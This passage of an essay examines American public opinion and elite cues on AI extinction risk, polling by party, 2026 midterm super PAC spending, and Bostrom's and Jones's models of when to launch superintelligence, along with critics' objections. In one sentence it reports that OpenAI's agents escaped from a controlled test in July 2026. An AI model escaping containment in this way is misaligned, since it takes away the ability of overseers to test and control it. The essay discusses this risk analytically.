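Besides using plain speech to make fear of AI respectable, one could try to make building AI disgraceful. In May 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller forecast a moral backlash strong enough to delay AGI beyond 2043. He expected unemployment, sex robots and killer drones to set it off. Talented people would then leave a field that cost them friends and marriages, investors would avoid it as they avoid tobacco, and suppliers and landlords would refuse its business. Governments would find a ban easier to agree on and to enforce, because ordinary people would report anyone who broke it.

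The essay took no position on whether this would be good. In the discussion below it, Miller was more favourable. He wanted "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not enough to get researchers hurt. A commenter who shared his hostility to the industry replied that nobody could control the amount that precisely. Bostrom, who fears the same backlash, also doubted that anyone could.

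So far the forecast looks half right. Communities have blocked data centres, though mainly over concerns such as electricity prices. But few people seem to regard AI engineers as moral outcasts, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in September 2026, which suggests that investors don't find the company shameful.

Miller's supporters could say that stigmatizing AI work corrects an existing distortion. If worried people keep quiet because "doomer" is an insult, making AI work less glamorous would let them speak. But if the pressure keeps growing, as in Kuran's model, people who think AI is safe will keep quiet instead, including some who know things the public needs to hear. Public fear would then look stronger than it is, and this would be hard to check.

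The proposed triggers are also a problem, because if people support a ban out of disgust at sex robots, their support is no evidence of whether they expect extinction. Miller cites chemical weapons and human cloning as cases where stigma made bans possible. Chemical weapons are the better precedent for his supporters, because people condemned mustard gas after they had seen what it did. Condemnation that follows evidence can express an informed opinion. Campaigners who stir up condemnation before the evidence is in, or with evidence about something else, create another distortion.

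Publicising facts is different because people who turn against a company on learning them are better informed, even if they are also angrier. For example, one reply to Miller urged people to point out that OpenAI's stated aim is to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

### From a Senate hearing to a bill

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman a warning Altman had given in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence could cause human extinction. Blumenthal then politely suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, a more normal concern.

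That autumn, politicians began to mention the danger with heavy qualifications. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that humanity could lose control of AI in the most unlikely but extreme cases. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that referred to possible catastrophic harm. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill's opponents in national politics treated AI regulation as an ordinary economic question. Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put America behind China, and J. D. Vance warned that it would protect the largest companies from competition.

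By 2025, Cruz and Vance were both discussing the stranger possibilities. On his podcast, Cruz asked Elon Musk, somewhat dismissively, how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. When an interviewer asked Vance, by then vice-president, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares's friends took both exchanges as bad signs, but Soares was pleased that the politicians were engaging with the question at all. That September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill for federal testing of advanced AI. The bill listed loss of control among the dangers.

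According to the head of CeSIA, 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by the middle of 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. He says that the number doubles about every five and a half months. That may describe recent growth, but over the whole period the number doubled only about once a year. The 39 were also only 7% of Congress, and members can discuss a danger without believing in it. In Canada, a campaigner from the group ControlAI helped bring about parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence. The G7's ministers included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction in their declaration on AI but left out loss of control.

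After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Cruz no longer sounded dismissive, and politicians could talk about human extinction without anyone having to recast it as a concern about unemployment. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence made much less progress. President Trump opposed it, and few voters wanted to stop AI completely. Overton's window referred to the policies politicians can safely propose, and these have changed less than the reasons they can give.

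The order of events doesn't fit his theory very well. In the theory, the public changes its mind first and politicians follow, but most Americans were already telling pollsters in May 2023 that they were afraid of AI. Politicians may have spent three years underestimating their voters' concern, as congressional staffers did on carbon dioxide. More probably, many of them were waiting until the issue could affect an election. Jasmine Sun noticed a change of mood among Washington policymakers in early 2026, in the same months that public opinion turned against data centres.

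## Cues from experts, companies and parties

Few people have the time or training to judge whether a future AI system could escape human control, so many adopt the view of someone they trust. Political scientists call such a view an *elite cue*, and it can come from a party, a scientist or a company. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, consider international issues especially open to cues because they are so distant from most voters' everyday concerns. Extinction from AI is even further from those concerns.

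### Borrowing a judgement or showing loyalty

Taking a cue can be sensible. Suppose a woman and her neighbour both put the chance that a pause in AI development would do more good than harm at 50%. If she thinks a certain scientist is right about such things 80% of the time, hearing him endorse a pause should raise her confidence to 80%. If her neighbour thinks the same scientist is right only 30% of the time, his confidence should fall to 30%. The endorsement has moved them 50 points apart, though neither was trying to please anyone. A split between parties after an endorsement therefore doesn't prove that people are showing loyalty. A voter may trust her party because it shares her values and employs people who read the bills.

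A loyal partisan takes the party's position because holding it marks him as a member. He is likely to follow the party even when it reverses itself without giving a reason, and to care little whether its leaders know anything about AI. Someone who uses a cue in place of her own judgement is likely to rely on it less once she has good information, and to want to read more when a cue surprises her.

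Experiments on other subjects have found signs of both. Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical free trade agreement to Americans and randomly varied which party supported it. People liked the agreement less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it, but were also more likely to look for more information. This suggests that some treated the cue as a warning to check, though others may just have wanted arguments for a view they had already adopted.

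During the COVID-19 pandemic, Baxter-King et al. (2025) ran 10 experiments with 85,191 respondents in total. Some endorsements from public figures divided people by party, some backfired and some did nothing. Facts and arguments did not always work either, but when they did, they moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction by similar amounts. These results suggest a rough test for AI. If news of an AI system attacking a company worries both parties equally, people are probably learning from it. If a politician's comment on the same attack worries only one party, its members are reacting to the politician.

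Loyalty probably explains more of the response to Donald Trump. Particle's *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised test by Politico and Public First in December 2025. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, while his opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him. The effects are large, but the money was hypothetical, and supporters could reasonably assume that a bill he backs would benefit them in other ways.

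### What the public made of the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 was close to a pure expert cue, since it offered a ranking of dangers and a list of names but no argument. On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,503 American adults what they thought of it, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers analysed 2,407 of the responses, using a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state so that the estimates would describe all American adults.

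An estimated 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support rather than agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

The researchers also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, pulled up by a minority with very high answers. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. Since 59% agreed with the statement and half put the risk at 15% or less, some people must have done both. Those answers could be consistent, because even a small chance of extinction could deserve priority.

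Many respondents probably improvised their percentages. In April, when Rethink Priorities offered verbal options instead of asking for a number, 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". That is hard to reconcile with the median of 15% given less than two months later, even if the two questions covered different periods. In June, 68% still worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Worry had hardly changed since April, although Geoffrey Hinton and many other scientists had spoken out in the meantime. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April (50% would mean no change).

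None of this shows whether the signatures persuaded anyone. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and answers, but not whether respondents saw the endorsers. To isolate the effect of the famous names, they would have needed a second group to judge the same sentence without the names.

### Experiments with AI messages

The same design would work for policy. One group might read that Trump had proposed a six-month pause in AI development, a second that Bernie Sanders had, and a third that Dario Amodei had, while a fourth would see no name. No well-known experiment has tested support for a slowdown, pause or ban this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift among Republicans, researchers would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group, more than the whole sample of many national polls.

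The closest test varied the messenger but did not include politicians. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI use. Attributing the message to a scientist or a journalist made hardly any difference. People seem to have responded to the message's content, although they may have found scientists and journalists about equally credible.

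Agreement among scientists may be a stronger cue than one scientist's name. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus raised support for AI. Campaigners who warn of extinction cannot honestly claim a consensus, because AI researchers disagree about the danger.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes *preemption*, the use of federal law to stop states from regulating AI. They described a congressional candidate to respondents, randomly varying the candidate's party and position. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state AI laws or speed up permits for power plants that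 supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Harris and Trump voters both favoured candidates of their own party who supported liability. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were very willing to turn against a candidate who supported preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, calls the fast-development position a political loser for Republicans.

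This experiment measured how a policy changes people's view of a politician, while a cue changes their view of a policy based on who supports or opposes it. The experiment still suggests a limit on party cues, because voters who simply copied their party would not punish its candidates for their position on AI. Toscano and Stone advise caution about how people say they would vote.

Respondents also judged quotations from well-known people without being told who the speakers were. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, and 32% with Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. These figures show how people judged the words alone. Showing a second group the same quotations with the names attached would have measured how much knowing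 the speaker changed agreement.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

For years, American voters had few party cues on AI. In *How new issues become polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) linked the early cooperation between the parties to this lack of cues. They studied 2019 to 2022, when states considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, before party leaders had taken strong positions, and found that AI did not strongly divide voters.

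In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that the order made clear where each side stood.

Republican voters have not simply followed their leaders on AI. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports that in July 2024 only 43% of Republicans wanted to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, though this was 20 points higher than the share of Democrats. A year later, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Trump voters opposed the idea by 44% to 23%, with a third unsure, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025).

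Three other surveys help show how the gap between the parties has changed since then. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues) reports a 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March 2026, and the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers a June poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute.

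| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Poll or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI threatens humanity's future | 60% | 53% | 7 | Eichen and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Oppose a moratorium on state AI laws | 65% | 44% | 21 | Institute for Family Studies |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
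| June 2026 | Government should review advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Star-Telegram |
| September 2026 | At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 43% | 34% | 9 | Politico, in The Blaze |
| September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 | Politico, in The Blaze |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos |

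The Politico figures and those for June 2025 compare people by their presidential vote in 2024, not by party.

Equal shares of the left and right in the Politico poll chose the highest level of risk, as The Blaze stressed, but 26% of the left and 17% of the right chose the next level, a significant risk. This accounts for the nine-point gap in the table. If about 700 respondents had voted each way, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five points. So Politico and ABC both found Democrats more afraid, and their results differ mainly in the size of the gap.

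The partisan gap on regulation shows no clear trend. It was already above 20 points in June 2025, and Democrats have long been more willing than Republicans to regulate business of any kind. The gap on AI's dangers looks newer. The Blaze's *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future* describes a poll from Biden's presidency that found Republicans more sceptical of AI than Democrats. By the autumn of 2026, the left was clearly more worried.

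Most of this change came from the left, as in the YouGov series on extinction, where only liberals became more worried. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that the share of voters who were very or extremely worried about AI had grown by 13 points among liberals in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters. Trump's enthusiasm for AI therefore seems to have alarmed his opponents more than it reassured his supporters. The polls can't rule out that conservatives would have become more worried too if he had warned about AI.

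It is too early to say whether the gap widened after Trump rejected a slowdown and company leaders called for one. Politico finished polling on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay appeared, so cues had little time to spread. The ABC poll, published in October, found a wider gap, as cue-taking would predict, but it used a different question. CBS News, polling in the days after Politico, found that expectations about jobs separated optimists from pessimists better than party did. A test would need results by party from the same question asked in both August and October, and no major pollster seems to have published such results on extinction or a pause.

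People who had voted for neither main candidate were much more likely to have no opinion. Some of these people may have lacked a party to follow, though people who don't vote also tend to pay less attention to politics. In the Politico poll, 22% of all respondents did not know whether AI development should pause, compared with 16% on the right and 13% on the left.

The Los Angeles Times reports that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats think their own party handles it better. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April poll that gave respondents little opportunity to answer "neither", and 84% of Republicans in that poll chose their own party. Some of that loyalty came from the choice of answers, because offering only two parties makes AI look more like a party issue than it is.

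### Campaign money and the November midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. Its main donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. It is unrelated to Politico's polling firm of the same name. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that by September Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First's main committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

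Both networks supported candidates in both parties, so voters could not easily learn a party line on AI from them. Voters may also have learned little about AI itself. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised American investment in technology but didn't mention AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Voters could therefore like it without taking a position on AI. Politicians who saw the size of the group's budget may have understood its message on AI better than voters did.

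The clearest warning to other politicians was the defeat of Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Since the side that spent more lost, money alone cannot explain the result. The race also caused trouble for the winning side. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million.

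Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won in November, with two races still undecided in the first reports. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%). This comparison overstates Leading the Future's relative success, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Those who lost included the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two linked committees had spent $4.8 million on her.

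Support from the industry did not reliably change what politicians said. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was then elected governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Democrats won the House after many of them campaigned against technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. In Texas and Ohio, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown made data centres a central issue and defeated Republican incumbents. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

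AI probably affected the result less than these stories suggest. In an exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten named government corruption, and a similar share named the cost of living. When asked to pick one issue, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second. Trump's approval was 38%, and his party would probably have lost seats even without any argument about AI.

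Candidates in the campaign talked more about electricity, jobs and billionaires than about extinction, though Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that technology magnates were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Most Republicans told the exit pollsters that they did not want a data centre in their area. They disliked the industry despite their party's support for it, but not enough to stop most of them voting Republican.

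The result may give voters the party cue they have lacked. Leading Democrats have promised to use their new majority against "AI billionaires", while Trump still opposes slowing AI. If warnings about extinction become part of that campaign, Republicans will hear them mostly from their opponents. In Ma and Miles's experiments, people liked a trade agreement less when the opposing party supported it.

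## What weighing the trade-off would involve

Political parties, friends and famous scientists can lead people to state views on AI that they would drop after thinking the matter through. Recognising these cases requires some idea of what people would conclude after careful thought. For example, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. That would be strong evidence of distortion if every informed person would favour racing ahead, but if they would all favour stopping, the strong evidence would be how few people want to stop.

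Someone weighing the trade-off has to consider the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, the benefits if it doesn't, the downsides of waiting, and how much waiting would reduce the danger. Public argument is mostly about the probability of catastrophe. The effect of waiting matters just as much, because a delay that leaves AI equally dangerous only postpones the risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to quantify this trade-off. He adopts a *person-affecting stance*, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this stance, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, and the loss of later generations does not make it worse. But everyone alive will eventually die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than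 any human, to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

### Launching now or never

Suppose that people have on average *L*₀ years left to live without superintelligence and *L*₁ years with it. Launching it kills everyone immediately with probability *p* and otherwise goes well. Expected remaining life is (1 − *p*)*L*₁ if somebody launches it and *L*₀ if nobody ever does, so launching raises expected lifespan when

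(1 − *p*)*L*₁ > *L*₀, that is, when *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. For *L*₁, he imagines that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average remaining life of 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

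That number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only doubled remaining life to 80 years, the limit would be 50%. If it added 20 years, the limit would be 33%, as Bostrom also calculates. For someone who sees no value in living longer, *L*₁ equals *L*₀ and the limit is zero, unless AI improves life in some other way. Bostrom allows for such improvements by weighting years for quality. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the limit with 20 extra years would rise from 33% to 67%.

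The formula also treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that people see it that way. He observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying instantly, although the bet is break-even under the formula. Many people also care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one of the rates he uses, 40 years of expected life shrink to the equivalent of 18 and 1,400 years to 33, which lowers the limit from 97% to 44%.

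### Launching now or later

Even if the 97% limit is correct, it doesn't settle whether to slow down, because it comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. People who want a slowdown or a pause usually want a later launch.

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. On average 80% of the people now alive would survive to enjoy it. If everybody waits a year and research cuts the risk by *d*, the share who survive both the year and the launch is 0.9925 × (0.80 + *d*). Waiting saves more of them when

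0.9925 × (0.80 + *d*) > 0.80, that is, when *d* > 0.006.

On this measure, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, from 20% to 19.4%. Someone could agree with Bostrom that accepting a 20% risk is far better than never having superintelligence and still want to wait.

Bostrom's timing model extends the same comparison to delays of any length. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Let *p*₀ be the initial risk and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. The delay that gives the longest expected life is

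*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some of the results. A 10% annual fall means that a risk of 20% becomes 18% after a year.

| Annual fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
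| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The longest waits come with a high risk and fairly slow research. Waits are shorter when research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and when it achieves almost nothing, because people would die waiting without the launch becoming safer. The 31 years in the table corrects the 14.3 years in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A reader who reprogrammed the model for the forum discussion of the paper got 31.4 years, which matches the result from the formula.

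The death rate is a larger problem. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% a year, because people with that chance of dying each year live another 40 years on average. But most people die old, so only about 0.75% of the actual population dies in a given year. The model thus makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's wait must reduce it by almost 2 percentage points to be worthwhile in Bostrom's model, compared with 0.6 at the actual death rate. If that 20% risk falls by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is too long, because today's population would age in the meantime and a war or pandemic could kill many more people, but the best delay would probably still be several years.

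### Fast to the capability, slow to release

Bostrom's preferred strategy comes from a more elaborate model, in which the pace of safety research changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects rapid progress for a few months and diminishing returns after that.

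In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available immediately with a 20% risk. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, to about 14%, and then by 25% over the next year, to about 10.5%. Progress then slows to 5% a year. Another year of waiting would remove only about half a percentage point, too little to make up for the people who would die in that time, so the best pause is 1.3 years. If AGI would normally be ten years away and developers could go faster, the model favours building it at once and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

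People who want to slow AI now will object that this plan relies on a pause when pausing is hardest. A company that rushes to AGI and then finds a rival close behind may launch at 20% after all. Bostrom acknowledges that any company's lead is currently a few months at most. He also models all the danger as coming at launch, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test in July 2026. A system advanced enough to be worth studying may be able to do harm before anybody releases it.

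He also models tests that a system can pass or fail, with developers launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones. Such tests shorten the average wait in some scenarios and lengthen it in others. So the best policy may be a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed launch date.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy, because nobody can choose the date of superintelligence. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work into military programmes and less careful countries. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly when it ended. It might also never end, which was his worry in the 2023 interview. He is least troubled by a pause in which a leading company uses up its lead on precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international prohibition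 worries him more because AI development could not continue anywhere. He also says that if a medical breakthrough without superintelligence made people confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

### How much safety a delay buys

No one has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the rates in Bostrom's tables are assumptions. The economics paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator could promise without knowing the rate. It models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, researching safety and making AI more capable. The model's figures come largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts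 at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI during that time.

Suppose the regulator wants to keep the danger to about 1% a month and the delay to no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without further safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if all the computing power goes to safety research. If that research is half as productive, the regulator cannot meet both limits.

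Gan also distinguishes the danger of having a powerful system in use from the danger of creating a stronger one. Slower development still leads to the same stronger systems, and people live with each one for longer. A slowdown could therefore increase the total risk unless the extra months produce enough useful safety research. In one of Gan's policies, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety and then develops AI at the usual full speed, which delays every milestone by the length of that first stage. By then its supply of computing power has grown, so development needs a smaller share, leaving more for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, since the 75% is itself a judgement.

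### What wealth is worth

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept for higher living standards. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. In this model, people should stop using it when another year's growth is no longer worth the danger.

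Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI brings a loss of 1% of *v* and a gain of 10%, so people should continue until *v* reaches 10. In the United States today *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. *v* rises as people grow richer, because an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

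How fast *v* rises depends on the *curvature of utility*, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling no matter how rich people become.

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction accepted |
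|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The acceptable risk from the same AI falls from one in three to one in 25 when γ goes from 1 to 2. With γ at 2, well-being today is 6 on a scale where infinite wealth would reach only 7, so even a single gamble that offered infinite wealth would justify at most a 14% chance of extinction (1 − 6/7). The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using the AI immediately at either value of γ. Jones says he made up both percentages to illustrate the trade-off.

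Jones finds that if AI also greatly reduces mortality, large existential risks can become acceptable even to people who would risk little for money. Extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away, and they lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. Two people who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about how fast to develop AI because one expects cures and the other expects cheaper goods.

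The trade-off also depends on personal circumstances. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people would in exchange for higher living standards. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, while a healthy 25-year-old has less to lose by waiting.

Models of this kind are easy to get wrong. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) summarised Jones's work for non-economists and extended it to decisions about pausing. Houlden's analysis was corrected in August 2025 because faulty code had missed cases in which a pause was the best choice.

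### Objections to counting only the living

Most of Bostrom's critics accept his arithmetic but object to its inputs. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom left out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make their survival a central concern of people who study existential risk. Including them would change the calculation a great deal, because ordinary deaths during a delay, though tragic, don't end humanity. From an *impersonal* stance, which counts everyone who might ever live, the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this were 0.1% a year. With a 20% risk from AI, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut that risk by just 0.08 percentage points. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that this stance could justify very long delays.

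Even a modest concern for later generations greatly lengthens the delay people would accept. The forum reader who corrected Bostrom's table also supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, they would expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and the delay would grow from 8 months to 11 years. The risk would be about 6% after 11 years, compared with almost 19% after 8 months.

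Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, called the person-affecting stance sociopathic as a basis for public decisions. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality, and he added that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens, often with borrowed money that later generations must repay. He said he did not endorse the stance as a complete moral view, but thought it deserved some weight and that someone should work out its implications. His reply supports giving future people less weight than the living, but not ignoring them, and the reader's calculation shows how much even a small weight can matter.

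The effect of parents' love is harder to settle. Jan Kulveit, another forum critic, pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of their own years of life includes neither. Bostrom had argued that a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers, so these wishes roughly cancel out. That argument works for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out unborn grandchildren, whom a parent may also care about.

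Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. A patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life, but a company that launches superintelligence risks everybody's. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is fair, but it does not address Häggström's demand. Any rule about consent would also bind people who disagree with it, including dying patients who would rather take the risk.

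Another commenter cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of humanity killed. On the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Yet hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, even though humanity would then survive. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. His reply weakens the comparison, but he also concedes that life expectancy alone cannot justify a launch.

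### Objections to the medical assumptions

The 1,400-year figure holds only if the treatments work and everybody gets them. One commenter asked what would happen if they reached only about 3,000 billionaires. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. That is an extreme case, but slow or unequal access would also lower the limit. So would the possibility that AI's owners use it to enslave everyone else, which another commenter feared more than extinction. However, Bostrom says a badly aligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would raise the limit.

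Others asked why medicine should have to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom's tables include cases in which death rates fall sharply without superintelligence, but he does not estimate how likely they are. This omission is important because he says such a breakthrough could delay the best launch date considerably. In the discussion he agreed that better longevity medicine, or better methods of freezing bodies for later revival, would justify a slower approach, but he thought progress on ageing had been slow and noted that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen.

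Häggström and Kulveit both expect people to quote the paper as a general case for speed and forget its qualifications. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Using the paper to argue for the fastest possible launch would also misread its results, since many of its tables favour waiting.

### Why careful people can disagree

An 80-year-old widower has good reason to want superintelligence soon if he puts the risk at 5%, doubts that research will reduce it much and hopes that AI will cure his illness. A healthy 30-year-old woman has good reason to want a delay if she puts the risk at 20%, thinks that a few years of research could halve it and hopes for grandchildren. Both could reach these views without following a party, hiding a belief or copying friends. Better information might bring their estimates of the risk closer together, but they could still disagree because their ages and hopes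 differ.

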